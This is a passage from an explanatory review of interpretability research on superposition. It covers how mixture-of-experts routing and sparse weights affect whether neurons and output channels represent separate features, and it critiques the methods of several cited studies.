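The weights showed the same mixture. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the teachers' weight vectors, counting the teacher neurons most associated with it more heavily. This average typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the associations. A student neuron is roughly a blend of many teacher neurons, though the average leaves much of its weight vector unexplained.

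The experiment shows that a dense layer can combine the neurons into far fewer, with moderate error. It doesn't test whether limiting the number of nonzero weights in the student would have kept the neurons separate. A student with 8,192 neurons and as many nonzero weights as the narrow one would test this directly.

### When only active neurons cost compute

Superposition is useful when the number of neurons is limited, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the more basic limit is on computation. In an ordinary network, each neuron uses the same amount of computation whether or not it is active. If only active neurons use computation, several separate neurons use almost the same amount as one shared neuron.

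For example, suppose a neuron serves ten independent features, each present in 1% of inputs. At least one feature is present, and the neuron active, 9.6% of the time. Ten separate neurons would be active a total of 0.1 times per input on average, or about 5% more often. The difference comes entirely from inputs with two or more of the features, where sharing a neuron would cause interference. Elhage and colleagues' preliminary calculations also suggested that superposition is not the best choice when only active neurons are counted, although it becomes nearly as good as separate neurons in the limit.

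Real networks can't save compute this precisely, because finding out whether a neuron is active normally requires computing its input. A mixture-of-experts model approximates the idea by dividing neurons into blocks called experts. A small router selects a few experts for each input, and the model skips the rest. For example, it can skip neurons for German text when the text is French. This saves compute, but the skipped neurons still take up memory.

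Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea with the kind of autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used. A dense model compressed 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions, while mixture-of-experts models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts represented fewer features per dimension, and the number tended to level off at about one, the most that fits without superposition.

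The dense model again did better, with a reconstruction loss roughly 0.03 to 0.08 lower at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. But it used all 20 dimensions for every input, while the mixtures used only four or five. When Chaudhari and colleagues held the number of active dimensions fixed in smaller tests with two or three features, adding experts generally reduced superposition and lowered the average loss. As with sparse weights, separation reduces capability when total size is fixed, but can improve it when only the active size is fixed.

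These comparisons leave out the router, which has 2,000 weights in the 20-expert model, as many as the dense model's whole weight matrix. The router also reads the original features before compression, whereas in a transformer it would have to read a residual stream where features may already overlap. The measure of features per dimension divides by the number of experts used per input, which rises from one to five across the three mixtures. If the usage weights in the formula add up to 1, as its definition suggests, this division alone would lower the measure for models with more experts.

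Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture that needs no superposition, with one expert for every possible combination of active features. For 100 features with five active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts. Routing can therefore replace superposition completely in principle, but it may need enormous storage.

### Experts in language models

*The Expert Strikes Back* presents evidence that mixtures are less polysemantic than dense models. It tests how well a classifier can detect each of 58 concepts from the activity of one neuron or a few. Classifiers did better with neurons from mixtures, most clearly when they could use only one neuron. Total size doesn't explain the difference, because one mixture did better than a dense model with about the same total number of weights, even though the dense model had seven times as many active weights.

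However, this test shows whether some neuron represents a concept, but not whether that neuron also responds to other concepts. It also used only tokens that were routed to the expert being tested, which may leave out other things the neuron responds to. The results for each concept came from the best expert, so models with many experts had more chances to do well.

Separate neurons inside experts may still write to the same channels. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary mixture of experts with one in which each expert writes only to its own channel. Both select 38 of 768 experts per layer for each token. To score readability, the researchers had a language model describe what each output channel responds to, then measured how much better that description fitted the channel's examples than a description of another channel did.

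| Model | Total parameters | Operations per token | Loss | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary mixture | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| One channel per expert | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The model with separate outputs was more readable than the dense model and had a slightly lower loss, with nearly equal compute per token. Its loss was about 0.2 higher than the ordinary mixture's, though some of that difference may be due to its having fewer parameters. The ordinary mixture had the least readable outputs, so routing alone doesn't separate what experts write. A separate channel doesn't guarantee a single feature either, since readability rose further, to 0.556, when Mankash and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the model with separate channels. The channels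 are separate only within a layer's own output, because attention and later layers can mix them again.

Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights so that a model can have more nonzero weights without being forced to compute in superposition. For example, a model with 16 experts of a million nonzero weights each would have 16 million in total, but a token that goes through one expert would use only a million of them. Each expert could also write to only a few channels, which might reduce the mixing that Mankash and colleagues found in ordinary mixture-of-experts models. But two experts could still write unrelated features to the same channel, so a test of this design would need to examine the channels as well as the neurons inside each expert.
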